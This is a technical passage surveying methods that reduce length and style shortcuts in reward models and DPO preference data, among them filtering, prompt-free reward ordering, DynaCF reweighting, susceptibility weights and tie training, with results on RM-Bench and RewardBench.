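If the copy without input gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and the other copy gives it 0.8, the feature's value for that pair is 0.68 bits. If the other copy gives it only 0.3, the value is −0.74 bits, because the feature made the right label seem less likely. The feature's score for the dataset is the average over all pairs, which can't exceed 1 bit when the two labels are equally common.

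On SHP, where the chosen response is the Reddit comment with more upvotes, the full text gave T5 0.117 bits of information, and the difference in length alone gave it 0.066, more than half as much. After Zhang, Behzad and colleagues repeated the shorter response until both were the same length, 0.031 bits remained. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length provided only 0.037 bits.

They then deleted every SHP pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which cut the dataset from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO on both versions. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.11% and shortened its average response from 108.8 words to 56.6. They compared this model with one trained on the full dataset rather than on a random 110,000 pairs, so some of the effect may come from training on less data. Accuracy on test pairs also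 doesn't show whether people would prefer the shorter responses.

Unlike length balancing, this rule does not depend on which response was chosen. It therefore deletes pairs in which the chosen response is much shorter, even though those pairs are the best evidence against the shortcut.

Usable information could also be used to weaken any named feature, by deleting the pairs whose labels that feature predicts best. This amounts to a single pass of AFLite with the feature in place of an embedding. For length, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues preferred the simpler rule. Unlike AFLite, which deletes easy examples, their other main filter deletes pairs for which the full text has negative usable information. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, this filter removed 8,000 of 43,000 pairs and raised the accuracy of the DPO model's implied scores from 72.7% to 73.5%, compared with 71.4% for random deletion.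 On UltraFeedback, it removed almost half of the pairs and lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 71.0%.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Mao and colleagues applied the idea of a partial-input baseline to a strong reward model. They replaced each prompt in the training pairs with others from the dataset and recalculated the model's margins. The margins stayed centered around their original values, so the model was scoring the responses largely without regard to the prompt.

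To measure this for one pair, they split its margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. The prompt-free part is the number c for which:

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(−(margin with that prompt − c))) = 0.5

After subtracting c, the reward model has no overall preference between the two responses without the prompt. Binary search can find c, so there is no need to train another model.

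Suppose two pairs each have a margin of 3 with their own prompt. With two other prompts, the first pair has margins of 2 and 1, and the second has margins of 0 and −3. If all three prompts count equally, the average margin c is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Subtracting c from the original margin leaves a prompt-related part of 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. An ordinary data map would treat the pairs as equally easy, although only the second pair's margin depends mainly on the prompt.

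During training, Mao and colleagues repeatedly calculate c with the current reward model and update the model only on pairs where c is small or negative. They return the other pairs to the dataset, where the program can draw them again a limited number of times, so a pair that looks like a shortcut early in training can still be useful later.

They tested this on a version of SHP in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, a reward model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 quickly learned to score longer responses higher, and the prompt-free parts of longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs moved in opposite directions. With the new order, this separation largely disappeared. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, though both scores are low.

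In a second test, they copied half of the SHP pairs, added to each copy an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label to match. A model that uses the prompt can learn from both versions of a pair, but one that ignores the prompt gets contradictory labels. Ordinary training scored 46.4% on RewardBench with this mixture and 52.0% with the original data. The new order scored 51.6% with the mixture, recovering nearly all of the loss.

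The gains were larger with bigger models and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for Mistral 7B. RRM, a method that adds artificial pairs to the data, reached 77% and 70%. These accuracy scores don't show which shortcuts became weaker.

### Lowering the weight of fragile pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the current reward model to judge each pair, but it edits the chosen response instead of the prompt. Before training, it uses simple rules to produce versions of each chosen response with the same content but plainer formatting, less padding or a different tone. If such an edit changes the margin a lot, the reward model was probably relying on style.

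A pair's sensitivity is the average absolute change in its margin across the edits, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected response score higher. The pair's weight in the loss is then:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If an edit lowers a margin from 2.0 to 1.7, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If it lowers a margin from 0.8 to −0.4, the change alone is 1.2, so the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. A drop from 6 to 5 also gives the minimum weight, even though the model still scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, because the formula doesn't account for the size of the original margin.

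Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the worse response has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

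| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

DynaCF improved accuracy on Hard comparisons with almost no loss on Easy ones. But the smaller model only rose to chance accuracy on Hard comparisons, still about 41 points below its accuracy on Easy ones, so most of its style bias remained.

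Liu, Miao and colleagues argue that the risk of a shortcut depends on the model's current state and isn't a fixed property of a pair. To test this, they varied when they calculated the weights for the 4B model. Weights calculated once before training gave 38.5% accuracy on Hard, and weights calculated once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, both below ordinary training. Accuracy rose steadily as they recalculated the weights more often.

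This is good evidence against using weights from a reward model that has barely started training. It is less relevant to AFLite or data maps, which take their scores from a model that has already learned something about the task.

### Weights from susceptibilities

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses a fully trained reward model to calculate weights for the training pairs, then keeps those weights fixed. The method estimates how each pair affects performance on a benchmark and chooses weights to produce a desired change in that performance.

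They first trained Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the training data well. If the versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The susceptibility expresses this as a covariance across the altered versions:

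susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. Wang, Donoway and Murfet aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. They solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce this, scaled it up by trial and error, and retrained the reward model. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the labels of those pairs and made the weights positive. They also tried a finer target, with separate values for each of five kinds of prompt.

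| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weighted for the simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weighted for the finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The simple target reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. This is a much larger reduction in style bias than DynaCF achieved, though the model and dataset were different. Accuracy fell on Easy as much as it rose on Hard, so overall accuracy didn't improve. RM-Bench was also both the target and the test. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers had consulted it when choosing their settings, and both targets lowered the score on it.

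The weights tended to be lower when the chosen response was longer, but the correlation was only −0.23. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet based the weights on length alone, the reward model became more accurate on Hard than on Easy and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. Susceptibilities evidently reflect differences between long responses that a simple length rule misses.

These methods can still reduce accuracy substantially. On safety prompts that a model ought to answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% with the simple target. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs where the rejected response was a short refusal. These pairs presumably resembled the length shortcut, since the chosen response was longer, but they also taught the reward model not to favor needless refusals.

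The weights from Gemma 2 9B also reduced bias in the 2B and 27B versions, and to some extent in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the risk of a shortcut therefore seems to be a stable property of the data, although DynaCF's results might suggest that the risk depends entirely on one model's current state. A reward model can detect this property only after it has been trained.

### Adding pairs with no winner

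Tie training leaves the existing pairs alone and adds new ones. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in something irrelevant, such as length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, label each tie at random and train on it like any other pair. If m is the margin and both labels are equally likely, the average loss is:

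loss = ½ × [log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)]

This loss is lowest when the margin m is 0, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. Training therefore pushes the margin toward zero. Because the two responses are equally good, the model can shrink the margin by giving less weight to their irrelevant differences, without losing anything it has learned about quality.

The theory behind the method covers a simplified form of DPO in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and margins stay small. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that such a model will generally give some weight to irrelevant features, however much data it has. Chosen responses may have more of an irrelevant feature on average, or the feature may correlate with something that matters. If accurate answers tend to be longer, for example, the model gives length some of the weight that should go to accuracy.

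In the simplest case, adding ties multiplies the weight on irrelevant features by at most:

a / (a + (1 − a) × v)

Here a is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and v is the variance of the irrelevant differences in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and v is 5, the weight falls to at most 37.5% of its original size.

One test of the idea used DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as lobby size almost always pointed to the same hotel. Ties, pairs in which neither hotel was better, made up a further 30% of the data.

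| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary DPO | With low-contrast ties | With high-contrast ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the better hotel, as in training | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Reveal nothing | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Point to the worse hotel | 64% | 77% | 87% |

The improvement is large, and accuracy on the ordinary test did not fall. The models trained with ties saw more data, but that alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25% when the irrelevant features pointed the wrong way. Training on data that was one-quarter ties raised it to about 70%.

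In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model without ties, then add the ties to which it gives the largest margins in either direction. A large margin on an ordinary pair can reflect quality or a shortcut, but on a true tie it can only reflect a shortcut. A model trained with 500 ties chosen this way scored 92.1% on a hotel test with reversed details, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a test where emojis misleadingly marked the safer response, the scores were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage over random selection shrank as they used more of the available ties.

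Both studies used artificial shortcuts, and both trained with DPO rather than a separate reward model. Real ties could be harder to find. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the first study's authors about their work, suggests using the pairs that labelers call about equally good, which some companies apparently discard. In the comments, a reader asked what would happen if labelers could judge only how good a response looks. The authors agreed that tie training can't correct errors that even the most careful available judges make.

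### Deletion compared with reweighting

The methods differ in how much data they remove and in what someone has to supply beforehand.

| Method | Effect on the dataset | What it requires in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AFLite on pairs (untested) | deletes predictable pairs | an embedding |
| Data Checklist's length rule | deletes 45% of SHP | a named shortcut |
| Ordering by prompt-free reward | delays some pairs | other prompts to compare |
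| DynaCF | lowers weights to no less than 10% | edits that change only style |
| Susceptibilities | changes weights and swaps 5.3% of labels | a benchmark that exposes the shortcut |
| Tie training | adds pairs | responses of equal quality |

Reweighting loses some data too, because a training set with very uneven weights behaves like a smaller one. A standard estimate of its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the simple target in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's experiment, this gives about 75% of the original dataset. This loss is smaller than the length rule's, and the weights can be changed later without collecting data again.

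Both approaches require some knowledge of the shortcut. Reweighting can even require a complete list. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), for example, keeps all the pairs but penalizes the reward model when its scores correlate with listed features such as length or tone. Prompt-free reward needs no list, but it can miss shortcuts that involve the prompt, such as flattery, because one can't tell whether a response agrees with the user without knowing what the user said. Tie training can in theory weaken shortcuts that nobody has named, if some ties happen to differ in them, but in the experiments the researchers knew which features were irrelevant.

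The risk of losing real quality signals is harder to remove, because the same feature can be both a shortcut and a good reason to prefer a response. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues found that swear words help to predict which response in HH-RLHF is less harmful, but don't contain all the usable information. They consider this desirable, since some harmful responses are abusive. Deleting every pair that swear words predict would remove that signal, whereas DynaCF's minimum weight would keep a tenth of it. Tie training would keep those pairs unchanged and add others in which swearing makes no difference, such as two equally good answers to a request for realistic film dialogue.
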